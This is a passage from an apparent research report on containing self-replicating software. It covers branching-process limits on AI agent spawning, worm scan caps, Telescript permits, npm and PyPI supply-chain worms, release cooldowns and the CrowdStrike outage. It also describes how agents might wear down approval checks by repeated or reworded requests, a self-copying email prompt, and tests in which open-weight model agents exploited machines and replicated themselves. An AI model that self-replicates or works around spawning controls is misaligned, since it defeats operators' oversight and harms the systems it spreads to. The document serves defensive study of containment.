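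The claim that a total budget is needed above the threshold is better supported. There, refusing some copies makes an escape less likely but doesn't rule it out, and the remaining risk adds up with each new family. If an organization starts ten separate families that each have a 33% chance of surviving, the chance that at least one survives is 98%.

An operator also controls p but not necessarily b. A program loses almost nothing when it is refused, so it can keep asking, which raises b and therefore m. A harness that approves 10% of requests contains an agent if each copy makes eight requests (m = 0.8), but not if each makes twenty (m = 2). An approval check therefore needs a limit on how many times each copy may ask.

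*Spawn Freely, Act Sparingly* (2026) shows that making each agent safer doesn't help much if m stays above 1. A family that never dies out eventually includes so many agents that at least one will cause harm, even if the chance per agent is tiny. As the risk from each agent approaches zero, the risk from the whole family therefore approaches the family's survival probability, which is 33% in the example above. However, m counts only the children that inherit the authority to act. If each agent started 20 helpers in a sandbox and only one helper in 40 later received that authority, m would be 0.5. Under this model, operators can leave spawning fairly free as long as they are strict about handing on permissions.

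### A cap on the whole family

Above the threshold, Takashita limits a family's total activations, meaning the number of times any agent in the family starts. When he tested a limit of 4,096 at m = 2, no families escaped, compared with about 90% when nothing limits them.

This result follows from the definitions, as Takashita himself explains. A family that can start at most 4,096 agents cannot reach 100,000, and a cap of 99,999 would have scored just as well. An operator therefore cannot use the simulation to judge whether 4,096 is a good cap. At m = 2, a typical family that survives uses up the cap in about a dozen generations, and 4,096 agents could do a lot of damage before the last of them starts. A much lower cap, though, would interrupt legitimate jobs that need hundreds of agents.

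The cap is useful because it works for any values of b and p, even if nobody has measured them. It needs a reliable count, so the harness has to record every activation somewhere the agents cannot alter, and every machine that can start an agent has to check the same record.

### One decision for the whole family

The 1/b threshold assumes that the check decides each request independently, which is often untrue in practice. Copies of the same program tend to make the same request for the same reason, so a shared rule or classifier may give them all the same answer. Some harnesses also let a user approve a type of action once for the rest of a session.

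In the extreme case, the check makes a single decision that covers every request from the family. With probability p it approves them all, and the family multiplies by b in each generation. Otherwise it refuses them all, and the first copy has no offspring. The first copy still has bp children on average, but this average no longer determines whether the spread stops.

| Attempts per copy (b) | Approval rate (p) | m | Escape, separate decisions | Escape, one decision for all |
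|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 45% | 0.9 | 0% | 45% |
| 2 | 55% | 1.1 | 33% | 55% |
| 8 | 11.3% | 0.9 | 0% | 11.3% |
| 8 | 37.5% | 3.0 | 97% | 37.5% |

Shared decisions are worse than separate ones below the threshold, where separate decisions would have guaranteed extinction. Well above the threshold, shared decisions are better because one refusal stops the whole family. A defender who relies on being just below the threshold could lose the most from shared decisions.

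Real checks probably fall between these extremes. Suppose there are two kinds of family, equally common, and each copy makes two attempts. The check approves 80% of requests from one kind and 10% from the other, so its overall approval rate is 45% and the formula predicts certain extinction. But families of the first kind have an m of 1.6 and survive 94% of the time, so about 47% of all families survive. An operator who multiplies b by a single approval rate measured across all requests can easily conclude, wrongly, that the spread will stop.

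Anthropic's test of dangerous commands, in which a classifier let 11% through, suggests how this could happen. If each attempt had an independent 11% chance of getting through, an agent that made eight attempts would have an m of about 0.9. But a classifier may well pass the same command every time, in which case it would never block a family that uses that command. This example only illustrates what one would need to measure, because the test did not include requests to spawn and Anthropic did not report how consistent the classifier's answers were.

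Human reviewers vary more from one request to the next, but their decisions are not independent either. The testers in the same experiment refused less often as they saw more prompts. If reviewers of spawn requests tire in the same way, p rises as the copies multiply, and a family that starts below the threshold could later cross it.

Takashita mentions that a harness that remembers its refusals would violate his assumption. This violation seems helpful, because a copy that repeats a refused request is refused again. Remembering approvals, however, is dangerous. A cautious design would reuse refusals across a family and ask again before every new approval, although a language model might get around a remembered refusal by rewording its request.

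### A limit on total scans

Worm researchers had proposed a total budget two decades before Takashita. In 2005, Sellke, Shroff and Bagchi, in *Modeling and Automated Containment of Worms*, modeled a worm that scans random addresses as a branching process. A scan takes the place of a request to copy, and it succeeds only if it happens to find a vulnerable machine. With 360,000 vulnerable machines among the 2³² possible addresses, as in the Code Red outbreak, the chance of success is 360,000/2³². If each infected machine can make at most M scans, it infects on average

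m = M × 360,000/2³²

others in the early phase of the outbreak. For m to be at most 1, M can be at most 2³²/360,000, or about 11,930. For Slammer, with an assumed 120,000 vulnerable machines, the limit is about 35,790.

This formula does not include time, so a defender who counts scans does not need to know how fast the worm is. At Code Red's rate of ten probes a second, 11,930 scans take 20 minutes, the same as the reaction time that address blocking allows for that worm. A machine infected with Slammer would use up the allowance in seconds, and a machine that scans once a minute would use it up in eight days. In each case, the machine infects about one other on average before the limit stops it.

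The proposed system works as follows:

1. It counts the different addresses each machine contacts over a long period, such as a month.
2. If a machine reaches the limit, the system takes it off the network until a thorough check finds it free of infection. Its count then goes back to zero.
3. At the end of the period, every machine goes through the same check, one at a time to limit the disruption, and all counts start again.

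An unlucky outbreak can be larger than the average, so Sellke and colleagues also calculated how many machines a worm would infect in total before dying out. The table gives their results for a worm like Code Red that starts from ten machines. The averages come from the formula 10/(1 − m).

| Scan limit per machine | m | Average total infected | Total not exceeded in 95% of outbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
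| 5,000 | 0.42 | 17 | 27 |
| 7,500 | 0.63 | 27 | 50 |
| 10,000 | 0.84 | 62 | 150 |

With a limit of 10,000, the worm has a 99% chance of infecting fewer than 360 machines, or 0.1% of those vulnerable. A thousand simulated outbreaks closely matched the calculation. In one of the larger ones, the worm infected about 300 machines, but fewer than 30 were active at any moment. Lower limits give much smaller and more predictable outbreaks, which is a reason to stay well below the threshold.

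### What the scan limit adds, and what it costs

The throttle releases one new contact a second, or 2.6 million a month. A limit of 5,000 scans a month is about 500 times stricter over the long run, yet it lets a machine contact several hundred new addresses in one minute without delay. The scan limit also catches the slow worms that the throttle misses. If a worm like Code Red slows to one new address a second, a limit of 10,000 scans disconnects each infected machine in less than three hours, after it has infected 0.84 others on average.

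To estimate how a limit would affect ordinary users, Sellke and colleagues examined 30 days of traffic from 1,645 machines at the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, recorded when no known worm was active. 97% of the machines contacted fewer than 100 different addresses. Six contacted more than 1,000, and the busiest contacted about 4,000, so a limit of 5,000 addresses a month would have stopped none of the machines.

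The recording dates from 1993, however, when few people used the web, and a typical machine now contacts many more addresses. The scan limit also affects some machines much more than others. A web crawler that contacts one new server a second would reach 5,000 in under an hour and a half. The throttle would only delay a slightly faster crawler, whereas the scan limit disconnects the machine until someone has checked it. Sellke and colleagues suggested adjusting the length of the period to each machine's normal activity, which means more frequent checks for a busy server. A server that contacts 20,000 new addresses a month would need about four checks a month under a limit of 5,000.

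The scheme was described as working without detecting the worm. That is true while a machine's scans are being counted, but the scheme still depends on a check before the machine gets a new allowance. A worm that scans once every five minutes makes about 8,600 scans in a month and never reaches a limit of 10,000. If the check at the end of the month misses it, the worm gets another 10,000 scans, and its total eventually passes the threshold.

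The safe limit also depends on the number of vulnerable machines, which a defender doesn't know in advance. If the next flaw affected ten times as many machines as Code Red's did, the threshold would fall to about 1,190 scans, and a limit of 5,000 would allow each infected machine to infect about four others. Sellke, Shroff and Bagchi's 2008 journal version extends the model to worms that search nearby addresses first, which can find targets more often than the average density suggests. A machine without the limit can go on infecting others indefinitely, so the guarantee requires nearly all machines to be limited. Sellke and colleagues proposed enforcing the limit at a network's edge router if the network's owners would not install it on each machine, but left gradual deployment to later work.

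The scan limit works because nearly all scans fail. Each machine can make thousands of attempts within its own budget and still cause less than one new infection on average. A separate limit for each agent would do little when requests to spawn nearly always succeed. If each agent can start just two new agents, the population can double every generation without any agent exceeding its limit. To contain that growth, the first agent and all its descendants have to share one budget.

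### Cohen's limit on sharing

Another way to end a chain of copies is to limit its length. Fred Cohen, whose experiments in 1983 gave the computer virus its name, described such a limit in a paper that was mostly about how hard viruses are to stop. Cohen (1987), in *Computer Viruses*, called it a "flow distance" policy. Every piece of information carries a number that records how many times people have shared it. Two rules keep the number up to date:

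- When a program combines several inputs, its output takes the highest of their numbers.
- When one user shares information with another, the number goes up by one.

The system makes information unusable once its distance exceeds a set threshold. For example, if the threshold is 8 and a user shares a distance-8 file with a distance-2 process, the process moves to distance 9. Everything it writes afterwards also has distance 9, so nobody can use it.

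With a threshold of 1, you can accept a program from a colleague you trust without worrying about whom that colleague trusts, because your colleague can't pass on anything received from someone else. But the policy limits only the depth of the spread. If each infected user passes a virus to 100 new users, a threshold of 2 still allows it to reach 10,100 users. Cohen also acknowledged that if every user can share directly with every other, a virus might reach anyone in a single step. *AgentSpawn* (2026) proposes a similar depth limit for AI agents, allowing a parent, its children and its grandchildren. A limit of eight children per agent would cap the total at 73 agents, but without such a limit the total is unbounded.

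The distances also tend to rise. If someone writes a report with a program that has just read a file with distance 7, the report gets a distance of at least 7, even if it uses nothing from the file. Cohen argued that a system could avoid such mistakes only by tracing exactly which information influenced which, and no practical method is known for doing that in general. A system that assumes influence wherever it is possible keeps marking harmless information as unusable, until users can share almost nothing. Taser had much the same difficulty in determining which files an intruder had affected.

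### Telescript's permits

In the 1990s, the company General Magic built a budget for a whole family into Telescript, a programming language for "mobile agents". These programs could move between computers while running, for example to look for theater tickets for their owners. They had no connection with language models, but they raised the same worry about unlimited copying. A summary of the language that Johnson (1994) forwarded to a mailing list in *Info on Telescript* called secure permits "crucial" to stop agents from cloning themselves until the system crashed.

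*Mobile Agent White Paper* (White, 1996) describes permits that could grant an agent the right to perform a certain kind of operation, such as creating other agents. A permit could also limit the agent's lifetime in seconds, its size in bytes, and the amount of computation it used, a limit White called the agent's allowance. An agent could read its permit but not increase it. The system blocked any operation the agent had no right to perform, and destroyed the agent if it exceeded one of the limits.

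An agent that created others could give them only capabilities that it had itself, and it had to share its allowance with them. Suppose an agent with an allowance of 1,000 units creates a second agent and gives it 400. The first agent now has 600, and however the two divide these amounts among further agents, all the agents together can never use more than 1,000. If an agent needs at least 10 units to do anything, no more than 100 agents can ever be active. This limit holds for any branching rate, whether or not the copies behave alike.

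Sharing also removes the need for a central count, because each agent carries its own part of the budget. The computers it visits only have to enforce that part and make sure that no agent gives away more than it has. Limiting each agent's lifetime would not achieve the same thing by itself, since an agent could start a successor with a fresh lifetime just before its own ran out. *Spawn Freely, Act Sparingly* describes a related system that reserves a risk budget along each line of descent, which keeps the risk of harm within a set bound even when m is above 1.

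In Telescript, an agent's owner, the operator of the network region and the "place" the agent was visiting could each issue a permit, and the agent could do only what all three allowed. If a careless owner sent out an agent with a huge allowance, a server could still restrict what the agent did there, but only until it left.

Destroying an agent that runs out of allowance can leave its work half done, for example with flowers ordered but no theater tickets, and no agent left to cancel the order. To guard against this, a Telescript agent could set itself a stricter temporary limit, and exceeding that limit produced a warning instead of destroying the agent. In White's example, a shopping agent restricts itself to 90% of its remaining time and computation so it can still return home and report if the trip takes longer than expected.

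Permits limit how much a family of agents can do but not how harmful each action is, so a single permitted purchase could still be very harmful. An owner can also undo the guarantee by granting a new allowance whenever an agent runs out. If an approval check usually grants requests for new allowances, the size of the family again depends on how often the check refuses.

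## How do software publishers delay, quarantine and withdraw releases today?

Most software contains code that its developers downloaded from a package registry, a public library of reusable code. Two of the largest are npm, GitHub's registry for JavaScript, and the Python Package Index (PyPI). Anyone with an account can publish a package, and new versions have traditionally become available worldwide within seconds (Nesbitt, *package managers need to cool down*, 2026). An attacker who can publish a new version of a popular package doesn't have to find vulnerable machines, because the machines that use the package download the new version themselves.

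### How a worm uses a registry

A developer lists the packages a project needs, often with a rule such as "any version from 2.0 up to 3.0". The installer fetches the newest version that fits, then the packages that version depends on, and so on. Tools such as GitHub's Dependabot look for new versions and propose updates. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which 56% of configured Dependabot schedules were daily and other automatic tools accepted about 8% of its proposals.

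A registry worm starts with one infected package. When a developer or an automated build system installs it, the worm searches the machine for publishing credentials. It then adds itself to the victim's packages and publishes them as routine updates, which other developers install. A virus throttle would hardly slow the worm, because it contacts the same few services as the developer.

Suppose each stolen account can publish k packages, each infected package reaches v new publishing accounts an hour, and the registry withdraws it after T hours. The reproduction number is then

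m = kvT

If each account has ten packages and each infected package compromises one new account every 20 hours, kv is 0.5 an hour, so the registry has to withdraw infected packages within two hours. These numbers are invented, but they show why a maintainer with many popular packages is a valuable target.

### Shai-Hulud and its successors

Shai-Hulud was the first large worm of this kind on npm. GitHub learned of it on September 14, 2025. According to GitHub's *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain* (2025), the company removed more than 500 infected packages and blocked uploads that contained known traces of the worm. Briefly's *GitHub Boosting Security in Response to NPM Supply Chain Attacks* gives 195 packages and over 500 malicious versions, so GitHub's figure may count versions rather than packages.

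Blocking the uploads was a form of content filtering. Every npm release passes through the registry, so one filter there covers them all, as long as it can detect the worm. By contrast, Moore and colleagues had found that filters at even the 100 largest internet providers left some paths open to a worm.

Shai-Hulud returned in November and December 2025 with the ability to wipe data, according to Akamai's *Mini Shai-Hulud*. In the November outbreak, the security company Wiz counted more than 25,000 affected GitHub repositories (project folders) belonging to about 350 users.

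Several more outbreaks followed in 2026:

- **February.** The Hacker News' *Malicious npm Packages Harvest Crypto Keys, CI Secrets, and API Tokens* (2026) describes a similar worm in at least 19 packages, many with names resembling those of popular tools.
- **May 11.** Attackers took over the legitimate release process of TanStack, a group of JavaScript packages, and the worm spread to packages linked to Mistral AI, UiPath and others. Its source code appeared on GitHub the next day.
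- **May 19.** Attackers published 639 infected versions of 323 packages in one hour, according to TechRadar's *Mini Shai-Halud hackers publish over 600 compromised npm packages*.
- **August.** A variant called Chaindrop infected 444 packages in 1,381 versions, by the security company Aikido's count in IT Pro's *‘Shai-Hulud: Here We Go Again’*.

None of these counts measures how many machines ran the worm. The Chaindrop packages normally have more than two billion combined downloads a month, but that is a measure of their popularity rather than of the damage. The hourly figure from May 19 also reflects how fast a program can publish through accounts it already controls, so it is weak evidence of how fast the worm reached new accounts.

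### What removal leaves behind

Withdrawing a package from the registry prevents new downloads but cannot recall copies already downloaded, which is another instance of the output commit problem. In its analysis of the August worm, Microsoft advised organizations to delete stored copies of the infected packages, because build systems can reinstall them, and to rebuild any software that an infected system had produced.

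The stolen credentials still work until someone revokes them. The August worm could also change the settings of coding tools in a victim's repositories so that it ran again the next time a developer used those tools. Uninstalling the package does not undo that change.

Revoking a stolen credential can be dangerous. Akamai found that the worm of May 2026 left a program running that erased the user's home directory if the stolen credential stopped working. This is another reason to isolate an infected machine and stop the program before replacing credentials from a clean machine.

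### PyPI's quarantine

PyPI's administrators used to have little choice but to delete a suspicious project or leave it available while they investigated. Deletion destroyed the project's history, which made mistakes damaging. Since August 2024, administrators have been able to quarantine a project instead. Quarantine hides the project from installers and prevents its owner from changing it (PyPI, 2024). The owner and security researchers can still see its status, and an administrator can later restore or delete it. Administrators and a select group of developers can mark a project as potentially harmful, according to Strom in *CSOonline*.

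By the end of 2024, administrators had quarantined about 140 projects and restored only one. If they were right to remove the others, fewer than 1% of the quarantines were false positives. However, someone had already reported these projects, so the figure doesn't account for malware that nobody noticed.

In March 2026, attackers published malicious versions of two Python packages, LiteLLM and Telnyx. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) traces them to a publishing credential exposed through an earlier attack on Trivy, a security scanner. Reports differ on how long the malicious LiteLLM versions were available. Willison (2026) cites Daniel Hnyk's count of 46,996 downloads in 46 minutes. lilMONSTER, a security consultancy summarizing PyPI's report, says PyPI quarantined LiteLLM after 2 hours 32 minutes and Telnyx after 3 hours 42 minutes.

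At Hnyk's rate, every minute of delay meant about 1,000 more downloads, though many of these probably came from automated systems that download the same package repeatedly. He also found 2,337 packages that depended on LiteLLM, and 88% of them had version rules that would have allowed the malicious release.

PyPI has since begun rejecting new files for any release more than 14 days old. This stops someone with a stolen credential from adding malware to a version that users have trusted for years, which quarantine alone would not prevent. PyPI knew of no attack that had used this method.

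### Approval before publication

After the first Shai-Hulud outbreak, GitHub planned to make publishing credentials expire after seven days and to require a second login factor for publishing from a developer's own machine. It also encouraged "trusted publishing", in which the registry accepts releases from a build service that the maintainer has named in advance, so there is no long-lived credential to steal. The TanStack attackers got around this protection by taking over the build service's release process, so their infected releases carried valid proof of origin.

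Since May 2026, npm has also offered a queue for new versions, described in GitHub's *Staged publishing and new install-time controls for npm* (2026). Nobody can install a queued version until a maintainer approves it with a second login factor, so a worm with only a publishing credential can add versions to the queue but can't release them.

Anthropic's test showed how easily people approve dangerous commands when prompts keep coming. A maintainer who publishes once a month sees far fewer prompts, and a request to approve an unplanned release should stand out. Approval is less reliable if an attacker has altered a release the maintainer was expecting. The check also protects only packages whose maintainers opt in.

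In June 2026, GitHub added two measures to interrupt other steps of the worm's cycle. If someone changes the email address of an important npm account or uses a recovery code, npm blocks publishing from that account for 72 hours, which gives the real owner time to object. Version 12 of npm's installer stops packages from running scripts during installation unless the user has approved them. GitHub says attackers use these scripts to steal credentials without waiting for someone to run the package.

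The registry can also check a release before anyone downloads it. GitHub's *npm publish-time malware scanning and dual-use metadata* (2026) announced in July that npm would scan every new version, which usually takes about five minutes but sometimes 15 or more. The registry then publishes the version, holds it for a person to review, or blocks it. Publishers may be able to appeal a block.

OpenSourceMalware's *NPM Implements Pre-Publication Malware Scanning, But Will It Work?* welcomed the change but pointed out that npm already scanned every version after publication. In April, GitHub had said that a person confirmed each detection, because even a 1% false-positive rate would disrupt hundreds of legitimate releases a day. OpenSourceMalware doubted that people could review so many detections within five minutes, and concluded that GitHub must have automated the decision to block. GitHub has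 not published the scanner's error rates.

In September 2026, Aikido found four newly published npm releases containing a worm file that researchers had already documented, as Woollacott reports in *Is Shai-Hulud back?* (2026). The scanner's miss is hard to excuse because a known file should be among the easiest things for it to catch, though four releases don't show how much it misses overall.

### Waiting before installing

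Users can protect themselves by refusing versions that are too new. With a minimum release age, or "cooldown", of seven days, an installer skips version 2.4 if it was published yesterday and installs version 2.3 from last month instead. If the registry withdraws 2.4 before the seven days are up, the user never receives it.

Nesbitt tracks which tools offer it. The table lists some of the main ones.

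| Tool | Used for | Minimum release age |
|---|---|---|
| pnpm and Yarn | JavaScript | available since September 2025 |
| npm | JavaScript | available since February 2026 |
| uv | Python | in days or weeks since December 2025; fixed cutoff dates earlier |
| pip | Python | fixed cutoff dates since January 2026, then also periods such as seven days |
| Bundler | Ruby | available since June 2026 |
| Dependabot | updates in many languages | optional since July 2025; three days by default since July 2026 |
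| Visual Studio Code | automatic updates of editor extensions | two hours by default |

Some package managers still don't fully support delays. Rust's Cargo has the feature only in test versions, developers of the Go and Dart tools were still discussing it, and Nesbitt found no discussion at all for Maven or Gradle, two widely used Java tools. Developers can also easily bypass a delay by accident, because setting one in Dependabot doesn't stop them from installing the newest version by hand.

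Few projects used the option while it was voluntary. Tanaka and colleagues examined 1,462 popular GitHub repositories with Dependabot and found that 135 of them (9%) had adopted a waiting period by the end of April 2026. Seven days was the most common choice. Many of the 135 adopted a waiting period because a security tool had warned them that the setting was missing, which suggests that defaults and warnings affect adoption more than simply offering the option does.

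If a share w of potential victims waits longer than the malicious version stays up, the worm's reproduction number falls to

m = (1 − w)kvT

In the earlier example, withdrawal after four hours gives m = 2. If 9% of potential victims wait, m is still about 1.8. Those who wait are safe, but more than half would have to wait to stop the outbreak. Dependabot's new default could raise the share who wait much faster than voluntary adoption did.

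### How long to wait

William Woodruff, who popularized the term "dependency cooldown" in November 2025, examined ten prominent attacks on open-source software. Eight were discovered less than a week after they began, so a seven-day wait would have stopped most of the attacks from reaching users. Woodruff estimated that waiting a week or two would reduce exposure by 80% to 90%.

Ten cases are too few for such a precise estimate. Even if they were a random sample, the true share of attacks lasting less than a week could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 97%. The sample also includes only attacks that someone discovered, so short ones are probably overrepresented.

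The LiteLLM and Telnyx attacks suggest that even a short delay can help. Going by the longer exposure times, PyPI took between two and four hours to quarantine each package, so a two-hour delay would have been too short but a four-hour delay would have been enough for both. A three-day delay leaves a wide margin for attacks like these, but it would not protect against a backdoor that goes unnoticed for weeks.

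Attackers can also program malware to wait. The second stage of the February 2026 worm stayed inactive for 48 to 96 hours after installation. If researchers could detect the worm only once that stage was running, a three-day delay on new releases might end before the stage had started on some of the first infected machines. A seven-day delay would give researchers at least three days to detect it on machines infected immediately after publication. But the first stage stole credentials immediately, and scanners can inspect code without running it.

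The result also depends on which date the installer checks. For one type of package, Dependabot used the date the code was last changed instead of its release date. Code written 100 days ago but released yesterday therefore passed a seven-day check.

### Security fixes and who goes first

insanitybit argued in *on dependency cooldowns* (2025) that cooldowns also make users wait longer for bug fixes and for security patches that they often can't safely postpone, and doubted that cooldowns stopped many attacks.

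Some tools make automatic exceptions for security fixes. Dependabot proposes security updates immediately, and Hex, the package manager for the Elixir language, lifts the wait if the installed version has a published security warning. Others, such as npm and pnpm, leave users to list the packages that may skip the wait. An automatic exception works only if someone has published a warning, and it gives attackers a reason to disguise malware as an urgent fix. In the comments on Brockmeier's *Dependency-cooldown discussions warm up* (2026), one reader suggested requiring a formal vulnerability report for such exceptions, and another replied that anyone can file one. The first reader answered that an attacker might not want to draw that much attention to a malicious release.

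The risk of delaying a patch depends on the flaw. If attackers can try only 1% of vulnerable sites a day, a site that waits a week has about a 7% chance of being attacked during that week. Once a worm like Slammer starts spreading, a week is too long to wait, but Slammer's victims had left the available patch uninstalled for about six months, so a seven-day delay would have made little difference.

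In *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider*, Cal Paterson objects on moral as much as technical grounds, arguing that people who wait rely on others to install the malware first and suffer the consequences. If everyone waited, nobody would be left to discover the attack.

In a forum thread that carlana opened about the essay, Woodruff replied that users who wait mainly rely on security companies, which scan new packages because finding malware is good for business. He wrote that these companies had detected the attacks on Trivy and LiteLLM, and that this hadn't required anyone to become a victim. The LiteLLM case is less clear-cut than he suggests, since Willison (2026) credits Callum McMahon, who was responding to the attack himself, with reporting it to PyPI. His general point still seems right, because a scanner can read a package as soon as it appears, whether or not anybody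 else installs it.

Paterson would rather have the registry hold every new version for a few days before releasing it. Scanners and volunteers could examine the version in that time, and the registry could warn the package's maintainers that a release was coming. Debian, a Linux distribution, already makes new packages wait two to ten days before they enter its testing version.

A central queue would protect people who have never heard of release-age settings, and it would make stolen publishing credentials less useful. Woodruff agreed that a queue would be preferable but thought it would be hard to take instant publication away from developers who are used to it. A queue would also slow down a developer who maintains several packages that depend on one another, because each might have to wait for the one before it. It would still need exceptions for urgent fixes, so it would move that problem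 to the registry without solving it.

### Staged rollouts of legitimate updates

A faulty update from an honest publisher can do as much damage as malware. Publishers can limit it with a staged rollout, which chooses the first users deliberately and checks what happens to them:

1. The publisher installs the update on its own machines and then on a small, varied group of customers' machines, perhaps 1% of the total. Engineers often call this group the canaries.
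2. It compares crashes, errors and missing status reports with those of machines that don't have the update. Missing reports matter because a machine that has crashed may be unable to report anything.
3. If the results look normal, it expands the rollout to perhaps 10% and checks again before sending the update to everyone.
4. If a check fails, it stops the rollout and returns the affected machines to the previous version.

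The first group has to be large enough to reveal the fault. If an update crashes a fraction f of machines, the chance that at least one machine in a group of n crashes is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If a fault affects one machine in 200, a group of 100 has a 39% chance of including an affected machine, and a group of 1,000 has a 99% chance. Someone still has to distinguish a crash caused by the fault from ordinary crashes. Intermittent faults are harder to spot. Fiedler describes an August 2026 incident involving a canary deployment at PyPI. Some users had download errors on and off for about two weeks before a user's report helped narrow the problem to a single server.

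### CrowdStrike's faulty update

On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Windows computers running its Falcon software. Falcon runs inside the core of the operating system, where an error can crash the whole machine. According to CrowdStrike's root cause analysis, published that August, the update's new detection rules required 21 input values, but Falcon supplied only 20. When Falcon tried to read the missing value, Windows crashed. CrowdStrike's automatic check for such updates also contained an error, so it passed this one.

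CrowdStrike let cautious customers run an older version of Falcon, which protected them from faults in new versions. Customers had no such choice for detection rules, which CrowdStrike sent to all of them without a staged rollout. CrowdStrike withdrew a faulty update to these rules after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million computers had crashed. If CrowdStrike had sent the update to 1% of those computers first and checked for crashes, it could have stopped the rollout at about 85,000 computers.

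Withdrawing the update protected computers that had not yet received it. Many of the others crashed each time they started, before they could download the correction. Like the Altos that the Xerox worm had crashed, most needed someone to repair them by hand. This meant starting the computer in recovery mode and deleting the faulty file, which often required a separate key to unlock an encrypted disk. Ten days later, CrowdStrike reported that about 99% of its Windows installations were back online.

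The company has since introduced staged rollouts for detection rules and lets customers choose when to receive them. It also corrected the automatic check, added more tests, and changed Falcon to check the number of inputs before reading them. Customers who delay the rules are better protected against another faulty update but wait longer for protection against new attacks.

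## How do AI agents spread, and how fast have they done so in tests?

The worms described so far carry fixed code, so each copy does what the last one did. An AI agent can change its approach from one machine to the next. It also may not have to copy much of itself to spread, because many agents consist of written instructions and a harness, and the model often runs on a provider's servers, where thousands of agents share it.

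Agents can spread by three routes:

- **Passing on text.** An agent reads a message that causes it to send the same message to other agents, which do the same. No software moves between machines.
- **Installing a copy.** An agent breaks into another machine and installs its harness there, sometimes along with a model. This route is the closest to a conventional worm.
- **Starting or recruiting agents.** An agent uses a service it has permission to use, either to start more agents or to give work to agents that are already running.

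### Text that passes from agent to agent

Stav Cohen, Ron Bitton and Ben Nassi demonstrated the first route in *Here Comes the AI Worm* (2024), presented at the computer security conference CCS in 2025. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes the result as a prompt that copied itself among AI email assistants. The assistants looked up stored messages when writing new ones, so an infected message in one mailbox could end up in an email to another.

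Such a prompt can spread no faster than the assistants email one another. To take invented numbers, suppose an assistant sends 40 emails to other assistants while the infected message is in its archive. If it looks up that message for one email in ten and copies the prompt into half of those emails, it infects two other assistants on average. The reproduction number therefore depends on how people use email as well as on how easily the prompt can mislead the model.

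Gu, Zheng and colleagues modeled a similar process in *Agent Smith* (2024), with up to a million simulated agents that chatted in pairs. The infection was an altered image, which an agent stored and later showed to its partners. In each round, half the agents asked questions and the other half answered, and the image passed only from the questioner to the answerer. Let i be the infected fraction, a the chance that an infected questioner infects a healthy partner, and γ the chance that an infected agent recovers during a round. The change in i per round is then

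(a/2) × i(1 − i) − γi

The factor of one half appears because an infected agent asks the questions only half the time. This is the growth equation with restoration added, with a/2 as the contact rate. The infection therefore dies out if

a ≤ 2γ

and otherwise settles at a fraction 1 − 2γ/a. If an infected questioner succeeds 80% of the time, at least 40% of infected agents have to recover in each round to end the outbreak. With a recovery rate of 10%, three quarters of the agents would stay infected.

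Even if every infection attempt succeeds and no agent recovers, the number of infected agents grows by at most half in each round. An infection that starts with one agent would therefore need at least 35 rounds to reach a million. That takes about six minutes if each round lasts ten seconds, or five weeks if there is one round a day. The equation also assumes that agents meet at random and respond in the same way, whereas real agents run different models and mostly interact with a few regular contacts.

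In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) monitored agents running OpenClaw, an open-source agent program, on Moltbook, a real social network for AI agents, to see whether other agents' posts would make them less safe. They concluded that this interaction "may not lead to degradation of safety performance". This is mildly reassuring about ordinary posts, but a prompt designed to spread could have a very different effect.

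### What an agent has to copy

The model is often the main difficulty for an agent that installs itself elsewhere. *RepliBench*, an earlier set of tests by Black, Stickland and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, divided replication into component tasks. The models they tested passed many of these tasks but did not yet pose a credible threat of replicating on their own.

An agent can spread without copying its model. *Personality self-replicators*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, points out that a few small text files define an agent like OpenClaw, and that the program that runs them is freely available. Copying those files is much easier than stealing the weights (the numbers that training produces) of a leading commercial model. However, the copy depends on outside resources, especially a model provider. If the provider closes the account, the copy can't run.

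Alternatively, the agent can bring an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without the developer's involvement. The agent then doesn't need a provider, but it has to move a large file and find hardware that can run the model. Most of the recent experiments have tested this version.

### Guan and colleagues' worm

Guan and colleagues built a worm around an unmodified open-weight model from 2025 that fits on one data-center GPU, the type of processor that usually runs such models. They released it from one machine into an isolated network of 33 virtual machines, which included Linux and Windows servers, workstations and simulated smart devices. The worm ran without human help for seven days, and they repeated the experiment 15 times.

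On average, the worm correctly identified 31.3 vulnerabilities, gained full control of 23.1 machines and started working copies on 20.4 of them, or 62% of the network. Guan and colleagues describe the 23.1 machines as 73.8% of the network. That appears to be a mistake, because 23.1 is 70% of the network's 33 machines and 73.8% of the 31.3 vulnerabilities.

The worm occasionally rewrote its own code, so its logs could be wrong. Guan and colleagues therefore also inspected the machines directly and counted only the copies that both methods confirmed.

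Only 44% of attempts to take over a machine succeeded. The rest failed mostly because the model chose a suitable attack but made errors in the code. Each copy worked independently, so when one failed, another could try the same machine later with a different approach. Over a week, these retries made up for much of the model's unreliability.

The experimenters gave the worm a lot of help:

- **Easy targets.** Every machine had at least one vulnerability, and none ran antivirus software, an active firewall or a program that detects intrusions. A real company's network would mix vulnerable machines with well-protected ones.
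- **Prepared tools.** The harness supplied guidance on known vulnerabilities and ready-made tools for installing copies. With these tools, installation succeeded on 88% of the machines that the worm controlled. The model had struggled with the same job when it had to write the commands itself.
- **Processing power.** Copies in the main experiment used a shared pool of GPUs that the researchers provided. In a separate test, the worm installed and started its model on a captured GPU machine in 22 of 32 attempts.

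Guan and colleagues acknowledge that the shared pool may have made the spread look faster than it would be for an attacker starting with one GPU. The pool does not explain the more important result, that the worm could attack such different machines.

Code Red could infect only machines with one particular flaw, so a single patch could reduce the number of vulnerable machines (N in the growth equation) and slow the spread. For this worm, N includes every machine with any weakness the model can find and use, including weak passwords and careless settings that no software patch corrects. Some targets had vulnerabilities that became public only in April and May 2026, after the model's training. When the worm received public information about those flaws, it gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts (61%).

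### Palisade's replication test

The May 2026 Euronews article *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines* described what it called the first known demonstration of autonomous AI self-replication. Palisade Research, a US group that tests AI systems for dangerous behavior, ran the experiment. The researchers set up target machines, each with one of four kinds of web-application flaw. To succeed, an agent had to break into a target and leave a working model there with a copy of its own harness and prompt. The copy could then attack another machine in the same way.

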